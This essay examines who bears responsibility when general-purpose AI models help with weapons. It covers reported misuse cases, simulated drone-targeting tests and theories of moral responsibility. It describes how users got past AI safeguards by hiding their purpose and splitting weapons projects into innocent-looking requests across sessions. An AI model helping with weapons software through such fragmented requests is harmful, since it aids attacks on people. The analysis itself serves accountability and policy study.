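# The dispute over who is responsible for weapons work done with general-purpose AI

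## Who is involved when a general-purpose model is used for weapons

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of work, such as writing, coding and analysis. Well-known examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Engineers use these models to write software, including software for weapons. Some of those working on weapons are breaking the rules of the AI firm, the company that trains the model and offers it to others. Others work for armed forces that have bought access under contract.

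Both practices have led to calls for regulation, but people disagree about whether the duty should fall on the AI firm, the user (the person, group or state body using the model), or the governments that buy and regulate the models. The disagreement is partly moral, but much of it is about the factual questions of who can see what a user is doing with the model and who can stop it.

### Why a farm drone and an attack drone need the same code

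A drone that sprays a field and a drone that drops a grenade both have to work out where they are, correct for wind, follow a series of points on a map and release their load in the right place. Much of the mathematics and many of the sensors are identical. Something that can serve both harmless and harmful purposes, or both civilian and military ones, is called *dual use*, and few things fit that description better than programming skill.

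Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) examines how far ordinary coding skill carries over to weapons. The company's researchers gave each model a written brief, a simulated small drone and a fixed number of test flights. The model wrote flight software, received the kind of data a human engineer would collect from a test, and revised its code before the next launch. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model on this task, hit a parked car in a conspicuous colour on 80% of launches. No model consistently hit a car that was camouflaged or dodging. The graphics were far simpler than reality, so these percentages are a poor guide to battlefield performance, but the results show that models sold for general work can write working guidance code.

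This makes filtering difficult. Anthropic has added classifiers, programs that flag or block requests that seem to break its usage policy, but it expects them to be imperfect because the underlying engineering is dual use. A filter strict enough to stop every request that might help a weapon would also stop the maker of the crop sprayer. A user's record is not a reliable guide either. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that eight of the nine accounts Anthropic traced to one attack-drone team had done only ordinary freelance work.

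### What each party can see and stop

Suppose an engineer asks a model for code that keeps a small drone on course after it loses its satellite signal. The same code could be used over a farm, where trees and hills can block the signal, or on a battlefield, where the other side jams it.

If the engineer has an account with the AI firm, the firm receives the text of the request. It can refuse, review the account's history, and ban the user, but it mostly doesn't know the purpose of the request. Anthropic makes this point about a man buying goods for Russian defence customers, whose requests for price quotes and supplier lists each looked mundane. Even so, the firm has a view of weapons work that nobody had before, because it can notice a project while the design is still text. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to piece weapons programmes together from recovered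 hardware and public sources, generally after somebody had built something.

Many customers, however, reach the model through a cloud provider, and the model's maker then sees much less of how it is used. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud arm AWS rents out other companies' models, the maker does not receive the customer's requests or the model's answers, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For many models the customer can also choose zero retention, in which case AWS keeps no lasting copy either. A hospital or a bank has good reasons to want that, but it leaves investigators no record to examine.

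Some newer models come with stricter conditions. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review whatever a classifier flags. Some eligible customers are exempt until the end of 2026. AWS can also question customers by email and suspend those who break the terms or don't reply. The AI firm writes the usage policy, but AWS does much of the monitoring on Bedrock. AWS makes customers responsible for what they put in and what they generate.

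Unofficial resellers are worse for the AI company, since they may be the only ones who know who the end users are. Anthropic describes one that served researchers in regions where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

The user usually knows what the code is for, but may not in a large organisation. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The weapon maker, often the same people as the user, then joins the code to an airframe and an explosive and tests the result. The maker can see the whole weapon and can decline to build it. A ban from the AI firm is much less effective by this stage, because the code is already on the maker's own machines.

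The armed force decides where and when to use the weapon, and against whom. It is the last party that can call off a particular attack, though its officers may not know which parts of the software came from a model. Of the parties involved, only the government can legislate, control exports, gather intelligence and prosecute. It may also be the customer, which makes its position awkward.

Few people on this route, if any, see both the engineer's request and the eventual target, except where an armed force writes its own software.

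### Closed models, open-weight models and a case in between

The discussion so far assumes a closed model, which runs on the servers of the AI firm or its partners, so that somebody can monitor use and shut accounts. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the firm's knowledge, so the AI firm and the cloud provider may not be involved at all. The firm may still have a usage policy, but it can't enforce it by banning accounts.

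Meta's Llama models, whose terms forbid military and weapons uses, are the standard example. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes how six researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, nevertheless built a military question-answering tool on Llama 2. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do little about it. The episode is good evidence that Meta could not enforce its terms, but rather weak evidence that the tool had military benefit. The researchers had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that this could achieve much. Meta had an interest in playing the case down, but Reuters could not confirm the tool's abilities either.

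Since then the Chinese army has needed American models less. In 2025, a dozen tenders from Chinese army bodies referred to models from DeepSeek, a Chinese firm that publishes its models' weights, according to a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post.

Specialists largely agree that misuse of a model is hard to prevent once its weights are public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards on them as relatively easy to remove. Because prevention alone will not be enough after release, it calls for research on tracing harmful models and making society more resilient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized by IISD, a policy institute, also finds misuse of open-weight models harder to prevent and trace.

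How much this matters depends on how capable open-weight models are. In Anthropic's drone tests, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, hit a parked car on 15% of launches, compared with 80% for Opus 5. On the easier task of dropping a load within five metres of a stationary mark, Kimi K3 succeeded 83% of the time and Opus 5 nearly 100%. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open ones, but in its own tests the closed models were better at weapons engineering. A user can also combine the two kinds, as when a Chinese defence researcher in Anthropic's September 2026 cases ran a private model alongside Claude.

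A firm can keep its weights secret and still be unable to see how its model is used, if a customer runs the model on a closed-off network. Anthropic told a US appeals court that it has no visibility and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed its technology, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). This argument suited Anthropic, because the Pentagon was accusing it of interfering in military operations. It was also a significant admission, because it means that in such settings the firm relies on the customer's word that its rules are being followed.

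OpenAI has tried to avoid this position by supplying its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud. *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* (Urwin, 2026) quotes Katrina Mulligan, the firm's head of national security partnerships, as saying that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language", because a model in the cloud cannot run inside a weapon. This argument holds for a model that would steer the weapon itself, but not for the more common worry with outsiders, which is that an engineer could have the cloud model write guidance code and then copy the code onto a drone.

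### Two situations that public debate runs together

In one situation, outsiders use a model for weapons against the firm's rules. They hide who they are or what the work is for, and the firm wants to catch them. The cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 are of this kind. In the other situation, a government buys the model openly but wants fewer rules from the firm, and the two disagree over who sets the limits. For example, the Pentagon demanded Claude for all lawful uses, and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions.

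Remedies for users who lie about their work do little about customers with contracts, and vice versa. A better classifier may catch a drone team with a false story, but it doesn't help when a customer's contract requires the firm to switch the classifier off. A carefully drafted contract won't restrain people who lied to get an account.

The two situations differ in whether the firm agreed to the use, not in whether the user is a private group or a state. The Academy of Military Science, whose researchers took Llama without Meta's consent, is a state body, and Anthropic linked one of its own banned users to the same academy. Anthropic objects to particular users and particular uses, but not to military work as such. By its own account, it has given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, while US defence agencies used Claude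 for intelligence analysis and operational planning.

### Five things "responsible" can mean

Suppose an army's drone, flying on software that an engineer wrote with a general-purpose model, hits a crowded bus.

Moral blame is a judgement on how somebody behaved. The engineer who guessed that the "crop survey" contract was really for a weapon, and took the money anyway, deserves some blame even if no law forbade the job. Criminal guilt requires a court and an accused person, and usually proof of what that person knew or intended. The commander who ordered the strike knowing that the bus carried only civilians could be guilty of a war crime. Civil liability is about compensation. If the drone's manufacturer skipped a test that would have caught a steering fault, a court might order it to pay the families without sending anyone to prison.

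State responsibility belongs to the country as a whole. If the strike broke international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict, which limits how armed forces fight and protects civilians), the state whose army launched it owes reparation, even if no court convicts a soldier. Finally, a forward-looking duty concerns harm that has not happened yet. An AI firm acts on such a duty when it learns what people are building with its model and adds a classifier before the next drone flies, whether or not it was at fault for what happened to the bus.

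Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns that using AI for value judgements in war could open an accountability gap in which legal and moral responsibility do not coincide. The bus case has a similar gap even though no machine makes a judgement, since the engineer may be morally to blame but not legally guilty of anything. A demand that AI firms "take responsibility" could refer to any of the five senses, though it most naturally means civil liability or a duty to prevent harm, which call for quite different laws.

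### How the firms' rules on military use changed, 2018 to 2025

AI firms first set their own limits on weapons work. In April 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, by The Quint's count, signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage. They wanted a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". Dozens resigned the following month, and Google decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June 2018 it published AI principles that ruled out, among other things, weapons whose "principal purpose" is to injure people.

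This was much less than the petition had asked for. In *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, Kelleher (2018) pointed out that it was unclear which weapons the phrase covered, and that Google would still work with the military on cybersecurity and training. Google reportedly also said that it could not control all uses of its AI.

Google had promised not to build certain things itself, whereas OpenAI's early usage policy restricted its customers. Until 10 January 2024 that policy banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The rewritten version dropped the military ban but kept a ban on using the service to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer wording and room for national security work, such as cybersecurity tools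 for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the remaining distinction between military work and weapons work was weak. In her view, it would be disingenuous to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming no part in weapons, because command and control systems are part of how a weapon works.

Later in 2024, Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by the data analytics company Palantir and cleared for material up to "secret". Scientific American reports that Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems.

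Google removed its pledge on 4 February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) confirms from screenshots that the whole passage on applications the company would not pursue was gone. Google's blog post explaining the change did not mention the old promises, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted. In the post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote about a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win.

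Google and OpenAI had set their earlier limits voluntarily and needed no one's permission to withdraw them. The contracts followed within months. On 16 June 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million award to OpenAI for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains" (*OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*, China Daily, 2025, from Reuters). On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The same notice listed platforms through which military staff could already use commercial models, including the Maven Smart System, which carries the name of the project that Google employees had protested against seven years earlier.

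## What the models contributed in the known cases

While the Pentagon was signing contracts for general-purpose models, other people were using the same models for weapons work without permission. Most of what the public knows about this unauthorized work comes from a threat report Anthropic published on 10 September 2026. Anthropic describes six cases involving conventional weapons, which include missiles, drones and bombs but not biological, chemical or nuclear arms. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The company had reported on misuse before, but Volz notes in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that it called weapons software a new kind of abuse.

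Responsibility depends on uplift, meaning how much more a user can do with the model than without it. A firm whose model saved a missile team a few days of typing is in a different position from one whose model supplied a skill the team lacked. But uplift is much harder to establish than use. Anthropic's records can show that an engineer asked for steering code and got it, but not what the engineer would have done that week if Claude had refused.

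In four of the cases, people had Claude write software or design documents for weapons. In the other two, they wanted help with buying goods and gathering intelligence. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to each case and has since launched new classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives.

### The rocket cell in northern Yemen

Only one of the six cases led to a field test of a weapon. According to Anthropic, a group in northern Yemen was working on three projects at once: a guided rocket that used cheap consumer-grade electronics, a ballistic missile with a stated target range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Anthropic reports a test only of the rocket.

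The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies of Claude side by side, much as a lead engineer would run a small team, and gave each a job such as writing code, doing research or reviewing what another copy had written. Somebody in the group therefore knew how to divide up a guidance project and what to ask for, which is some evidence that they were not beginners.

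Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but missed others. The users hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session showed the whole plan. At some point they fired a guided rocket. Anthropic infers that the test failed, because the users returned within hours to ask Claude to work out why. The inference seems sound, but it doesn't establish the cause. If the motor or the airframe was at fault, the failure doesn't reflect the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

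By the time Anthropic banned the group, the group had already built its own simulation tools, which ran offline and needed neither Claude nor the commercial engineering software common in such work. It kept these tools after the ban. Anthropic also admits that it could see only a limited part of the programme, so it may not know how the group has managed since.

Anthropic did not name the users. Volz considers it clear from the context that the company means the Houthis, the Iran-backed armed movement that controls northern Yemen. CNN is slightly more careful and writes that the report appears to point to them. In *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, El Deeb (2026) of the Associated Press quotes a reply from Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau. Al-Assad called it "unreasonable and illogical" that the movement would rely on open sources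 to develop its weapons, and said that Houthi forces had built up modern production capabilities of their own during the war.

An official in that position would be unlikely to say anything else. But al-Assad denied only that the Houthis depend on such tools, not that somebody in their territory used Claude. His statement also fits fairly well with Anthropic's finding that the users already had hardware and expertise. If he is right about Houthi industry, and the cell belonged to it, Claude probably mattered less than the headlines suggested, whereas a small group outside the main arms programme would have had fewer engineers and more to gain from Claude.

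### The Russian freelancers' drone swarm

In mid-May 2026 a small team in Russia started work on software for a swarm of first-person-view attack drones. A pilot normally steers such a drone through its onboard camera, and it explodes when it reaches the target. The team called the project "DronDoc" or "Serafim". Anthropic believes the team was a group of freelancers with ties to a regional university who took civilian and military jobs, not a Russian state body. They claimed to have money from the defence ministry and from two state-backed technology programmes. Anthropic could not verify this, and freelancers looking for customers have an obvious reason to exaggerate their backing.

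Claude worked on the software the drones use to coordinate with each other, on their final approach to a target, and on ways of finding enemy drone pilots. The project team wanted a fully autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. A small language model on board would choose whether a drone should attack, observe or return to base. The possible targets included a "person" category, and the software could order a detonation without human approval.

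The team almost certainly expected the swarm to fly in Ukraine. It trained the target-recognition software on footage of fighting there, sorted the objects the camera might see into "enemy" and "friendly", and put Russian systems on a protected list. Its demonstrations repeatedly used the same strike point in the Donetsk region.

Anthropic describes tests in simulation and on real circuit boards, but no flights, which leaves much to be done. Software that correctly issues a detonation command on a workbench may still be unable to tell a soldier from a farmer when flying over a field. The team did move quickly, though. It started in mid-May, and the threat report covers activity that Anthropic had stopped by August 2026, so getting code onto real boards took at most three and a half months. The team may have brought earlier work with it, so the speed only suggests uplift.

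### Three Chinese users and a Russian buyer

The remaining four cases involved desk work common to any arms industry. In one, a user in China was developing a system to intercept torpedoes. Anthropic believes that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer and hoped to sell to the Chinese navy, though the user had posed as an equipment maker in the US defence sector. Claude drafted a specification for the fire-control system (the software that aims the weapon and times its response), a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a comparison, based on public information, with American systems. It also wrote parts of the fire-control software and a plan for testing them.

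After each draft of the proposal, the user had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer, then revised the text to meet the criticism. Anthropic says the gain was time saved on documents, software and rounds of review. The project was still some way from a usable weapon, because the specification was meant to win a manufacturer's approval, and certification and operational testing would come after that.

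The user whom Anthropic linked to the Academy of Military Science got further, but with software for planning attacks, not for controlling flight. With Claude's help, this user built a suite of about 16 modules and took it through 12 versions. The suite estimated what an opponent's radars could detect, how well jamming would work against them and which air defences to suppress first. Midway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases.

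The suite's quality is hard to judge. Anthropic published a count of the weapon systems that came up most often in the conversations, but cautioned that it reflects the user's interests, not what the user achieved. A program that ranks air-defence sites also depends on accurate information about them. The software could probably keep working after the ban, because the user had also connected it to the private model mentioned earlier, which ran on an internal network.

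The Russian buyer, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to search for suppliers, draft tenders and requests for quotes, and work out the cost of bringing goods in through other countries. The goods sought included German-made magnetic sensors, several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew. The work was mixed, as the buyer had also won a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

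Claude did the work of a procurement clerk, but faster. The requests for quotes it wrote were fairly innocuous, but its briefings for the buyer's director openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic could not confirm that every end customer belonged to the Russian state or its defence industry. One order was apparently already on its way, since the buyer had Claude draft a message changing its recipient.

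In the last case, a Chinese user who claimed to edit an internal defence publication and lead a team of three collected public information on foreign microwave weapons, including one designed to stop drone swarms. Claude helped search for the makers of one component, compiled a 23-page report and drafted briefings for senior party, military or security officials. The user hoped to find countermeasures and compare the foreign weapons with Chinese ones. Anthropic judged that the methods met the standard expected of a state intelligence service. But Claude worked from public sources, and competent analysts were producing reports of this kind long before language models existed.

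The count of six depends on how Anthropic sorted its material. Its chapter on surveillance describes a user linked to Iran who used public data to compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces in the region. Its chapter on hacking describes a group linked to Russian intelligence that stole a drone maker's development kit. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that the group used Claude to reverse-engineer the drone's vision system. A defence ministry would probably count both cases as help with weapons.

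### What the models managed on their own

The same day, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, published the simulated tests that produced the drone figures given earlier. The three flying tasks were hitting a car, dropping a load on a target and navigating with an unreliable satellite signal. The models had no internet access or human help.

For the car task, Anthropic varied how the car moved, how well it stood out and what surrounded it, which gave nine settings. Each model had five attempts at each setting and 12 launches per attempt, for a total of 540 launches. The score counted every launch, including early ones flown with code the model had not yet corrected, so a model's final program may have been better than its percentage suggests.

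| Task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked car in a conspicuous colour | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hit a car moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit the car, all nine settings together | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop a load within 5 m of a stationary mark | nearly 100% | 92% | nearly 100% | 83% | 92% |
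| Drop a load within 5 m of a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | under half |

Kimi K3's overall rate of 1.6% amounts to about nine hits, and nearly all of them must have been on the parked, conspicuous car. Opus 5's hit rate fell more gradually, to 30% when the moving car changed speed and the roadside was cluttered, and to 8% when the car's colour blended into the surroundings, a setting in which no other model scored a hit. These samples are small because the sixty launches per setting come from only five attempts at writing the program, and one bad design can spoil a dozen launches.

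Part of Opus 5's lead came from good programming habits. While it was still improving its code, it changed about 9% of the lines between launches, compared with 25% for Mythos Preview. It was also the only model that checked its work in its own small simulation before using up a launch. These habits are useful to any software team, which fits the earlier point about dual use. Removing a model's knowledge of weapons would leave this part of its advantage in place.

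Dropping a load was much easier, and the open-weight model, Kimi K3, was competitive at it. Anthropic tested whether the load landed within five metres of the target because that is roughly the lethal radius of a grenade. Kimi K3 dropped it that close on 53% of flights even when the target moved at a jogging pace. It almost always failed against a camouflaged car weaving between obstacles, while Mythos Preview scored 53% and Opus 5 scored 44%. With gusting wind and a weaving target, Opus 5 fell to 28% and no other model scored above 7%.

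The navigation task is perhaps the most relevant to a real war, because armies jam and falsify satellite signals. When the signal was accurate, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route. When the signal dropped out near the destination, Opus 5 got within five metres on about a third of its flights, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 ended more than 100 metres away. All the models did badly when a false signal drifted slowly away from the true position, and none succeeded on the hardest route.

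The Red Team also tested intelligence work, where the gap between closed and open-weight models was often smaller. When asked to locate Twitter users from a week of their posts, the Claude models were typically off by 20 to 31 km and Kimi K3 by 26 km, which is accurate enough to identify a city but not a house. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the 1,697 users within a kilometre of home, mostly because those users had mentioned a street, a venue or a university building.

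The models differed more in how accurately they located photographs. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 km, against 385 km for Kimi K3. The best players of GeoGuessr, an online game about recognising places, have a median error of 151 km, but the comparison is loose because they play with street-level images that they can move around in. In another test, Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess a set of invented social media posts that a human analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. Anthropic concedes that the posts were not fully realistic.

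Anthropic argues that the flying results are closer to a lower limit than an upper limit on what the models could help someone do. A determined engineer would have the internet, ready-made code and real test flights, and could correct the mistakes that held the weaker models back. This argument is convincing for programming but less so for weapons as a whole, because a simulation has no badly soldered connections and no explosives to handle. In the car task, the simulated drone also had the target marked for it in the first frame, though its camera was worse than some that armies already use. Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces testing on hardware, and that materials and manufacturing equipment remain an important constraint for now.

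### How much of this was uplift?

Anthropic acknowledges that its tests do not measure uplift directly. Measuring it would require giving similar teams the same project, some with a model and some without, or at least comparing one team's progress before and after it began using a model. The flying tasks had no human competitors. They show that a model can write the code, which is necessary for uplift but not enough, since an engineer who could have written the same code would only save time.

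The six cases also had no comparison group. Anthropic wrote that the Yemen cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) reworded this as software that would otherwise have required a team of engineers. This small change matters because it adds a claim about what would have happened without Claude. That claim could well be true, but a group may use a model because it is cheaper or more discreet than hiring, even if it could have found the engineers.

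Anthropic presents diagrams for the rocket and the drone swarm under the heading of uplift. They mark the stages of an engineering project at which the users worked with Claude, so they show how widely the users relied on it. The company went further in the same report's case of a researcher working on bird flu. It estimated that Claude's help had been mainly clerical, in part because Anthropic's classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models. A similar estimate for the Yemen cell would have been useful.

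Anthropic says the users in the four weapons projects already had the relevant expertise and access to hardware, which is the best evidence that Claude did not turn amateurs into missile makers. Nothing in the weapons cases supports a claim as strong as the one the company makes in its chapter on hacking, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. A hacker only has to produce software, while a rocket builder also needs a motor, a warhead and somewhere to test the rocket.

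People who know the field can still gain a lot from a model, because they ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong. A group with plenty of rockets and few programmers would gain more from a coding model than a group with neither rockets nor programmers. The Yemen cell may have been in that position, and its quick return to Claude after the failed test suggests that it found the help useful. Claude may also have helped to write the cell's offline tools, in which case some of the uplift outlasted the ban. If the cell wrote them alone, it was more capable than a group dependent on Claude would be.

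Claude probably helped most in the rocket and drone projects, where it wrote software central to the weapon. In the torpedo and procurement cases, it seems mainly to have saved office time. That can still matter to an arms industry, because finishing a proposal months earlier may mean finishing the weapon earlier. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, made a related point about state surveillance in an interview with Axios, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. He said AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient but was not changing whom governments target.

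The test scores can't be applied directly to the cases either, because some of the users probably had a weaker model than Opus 5. Anthropic found Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in the misuse it investigated, and none of the weapons work involved the Mythos models. The difference could be large, given that Sonnet 5 hit the parked car on 5% of launches. The Red Team relies on the six cases to show that the threat is real, and writes that people are already "successfully" using models for this kind of work. Those people have obtained working software, but the one field test in the record appears to have failed.

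Six cases are also little evidence of how common such work is. Anthropic picked them as the most notable and novel and states that they are not typical, so the average rule-breaker probably gets less from Claude than these users did. But a company can only choose among the users it has caught. It may have missed more careful groups, and it cannot see people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. The six cases could therefore make the models' contribution look larger or smaller than it is.

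Martin points out that Anthropic did not provide figures on overall scale. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the six cases are most of the weapons work on Claude or a tiny fraction. The company is sometimes more precise about individual users. It reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but did less well once the developer broke the work into smaller pieces. It gives no such count for the Yemen cell.

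Even a full count of Claude accounts might miss people who use Claude without knowing it. CNN describes a user, believed to have links to the Chinese military, who thought Moonshot's Kimi model was handling a surveillance task when the requests were being passed on to Claude. That case did not involve weapons, but a weapons engineer's requests could presumably reach Claude the same way.

There is little outside confirmation of the threat report's accounts. Martin says security experts have largely applauded the report, and finds its accounts of individual campaigns more thorough than those in OpenAI's similar publications. For some hacking cases, Anthropic published technical traces that other defenders can look for. Microsoft had already described one of the methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026. The weapons cases depend much more on Anthropic's reading of its own records.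 Two former US officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed the threat report before its release, but the comments Volz quotes from them are about biology.

Anthropic has reasons both to publicise misuse of its models and to keep quiet about it. It sells models with safeguards, and the Red Team uses its results to argue for protecting democracies' lead in AI chips. But disclosing that its product helped a missile programme is bad publicity. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, worried that some press coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew of the misuse only because Anthropic had investigated it. He thinks companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody rewards or requires it.

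These cases therefore do not show that Claude attracts more weapons work than other models. Anthropic indicates that it alerted other firms when it found the same people active on their platforms, but it does not say what those firms' models contributed.

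## Why responsibility is hard to assign

Even if somebody measured exactly how much Claude helped the Yemen cell, people could still disagree about who is responsible for the cell's rocket. Under a common formula, people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Thompson (2014) applies this formula to officials in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*. It contains three tests: causal contribution, control and knowledge. Most people add a fourth, intent, because they judge someone who meant to do harm more severely than someone who was careless.

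Suppose again that an army drone hits a crowded bus. An AI model wrote the steering code, and a bug sent the drone off course in a crosswind. A test engineer had noticed the bug and said nothing. An officer watching the video feed had ten seconds to abort the attack but froze. The minister behind the campaign wanted to terrorise the city, though nobody had picked out that bus. Someone looking for the cause would start with the code and the firm whose model wrote it. Someone who cared most about knowledge would focus on the test engineer, while others would focus on the officer's control or the minister's intent. A person who already wants to blame one of them can usually find a criterion that justifies it.

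Causal contribution is the easiest test to meet. The obvious check is whether the harm would have happened without the person's act, but this fails when two hunters each fire a shot that would have killed the victim on its own, because each can truthfully say the victim would have died anyway. Legal theorists therefore sometimes ask whether the act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough for the harm. Both hunters then count as causes, but so does gravity, and in the bus case so does the factory that made the drone's motor. The test rules out people who contributed nothing but can't rank the rest, so the other tests are needed.

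The AI firm and the officer had control at different times. The firm had some control while its model was answering the engineer's requests, but lost it once the engineer had a copy of the code. Months later, the officer had control for ten seconds.

### The problem of many hands

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) is the classic statement of what Thompson called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. Thompson observed in a later article that a leader who ritually "takes responsibility" typically suffers little, and the search for other culprits often stops there. If only the organisation is to blame, its members are either all equally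 guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when a weapons project uses a general-purpose model. The officials Thompson wrote about worked for the same government, and a commission could question them. Anthropic and the Yemen cell have no common superior, and the cell was hiding its purpose from the company.

Thompson advises describing the failure more narrowly. It may be impossible to name the person who caused all the environmental damage of a huge oil spill, but investigators can often find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. A narrower description also weakens the excuse of ignorance. Some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them, even without knowing which subordinate will commit them. By this standard, Anthropic could not excuse itself by saying that it had never heard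 of a rocket cell in northern Yemen, because splitting a forbidden project into innocent-looking pieces is a familiar trick that a firm with a usage policy should expect users to try. It could fairly plead that it took reasonable precautions and the cell got round them.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that joint action leaves individuals with too little responsibility. One reason to agree with them is that blame doesn't have to shrink as more people share it. If two people push a parked car off a cliff and it kills someone below, each can be fully to blame, and a third pusher would not reduce the guilt of the first two. Compensation is different, because the pushers can divide the amount owed to the victim's family.

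Unlike the car pushers, many contributors to a weapon do not know what they are helping to do. Thompson points out that even after everyone has received the blame they deserve, the total may fall well short of the harm, because modest mistakes can lead to a disaster. To address this shortfall, Thompson proposes that an investigation establish who did what, and that particular people then be given the job of watching for the same weakness and correcting it. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 made this difficult by declining to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs said that blaming them would have "blown the commission apart". The commission's proposals often left unclear who was supposed to carry them out.

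The same could easily happen with AI and weapons. On a rented cloud service, the model's maker, the cloud provider and the customer could each assume that watching for missile guidance code is someone else's job. Thompson would assign that job to one of them in advance, though he admits the irony that this involves even more people.

### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* occurs when someone has suffered harm but nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which there are too many candidates for blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 in discussing machines that keep learning in use, so that their makers can no longer predict what they will do. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) developed the best-known version of this worry for weapons.

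Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There is no targeting error. The machine understands the situation and has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly answer for the people it kills. Sparrow calls this the least we owe our enemies, and adds that prosecuting war crimes would otherwise be impossible.
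2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for the bombing unless they were negligent. An autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
3. The commanding officer cannot fairly answer for it either. Orders influence such a machine but do not determine its actions, so the officer would be taking the punishment for a choice that somebody else, or something else, made.
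4. The machine cannot answer for it, because moral responsibility requires that we could punish it. Punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move us, and no machine in prospect is capable of that.
5. Nobody can therefore fairly answer for the deaths, and it would be unethical to send such machines to war.

Sparrow accepts that in any war there will be some deaths for which nobody can justly take the blame, and objects only to weapons that typically have this result. That objection doesn't cover a missile that homes in on a target somebody chose. In a 2026 Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, Sparrow discussed a drone that had killed three civilians in Ukraine and that the press had described as fully autonomous. Sparrow doubted that description because the Russians had decided to attack gas tanks, chosen the petrol station and fired the drone in its direction.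 The drone only had to recognise the tanks and crash into them.

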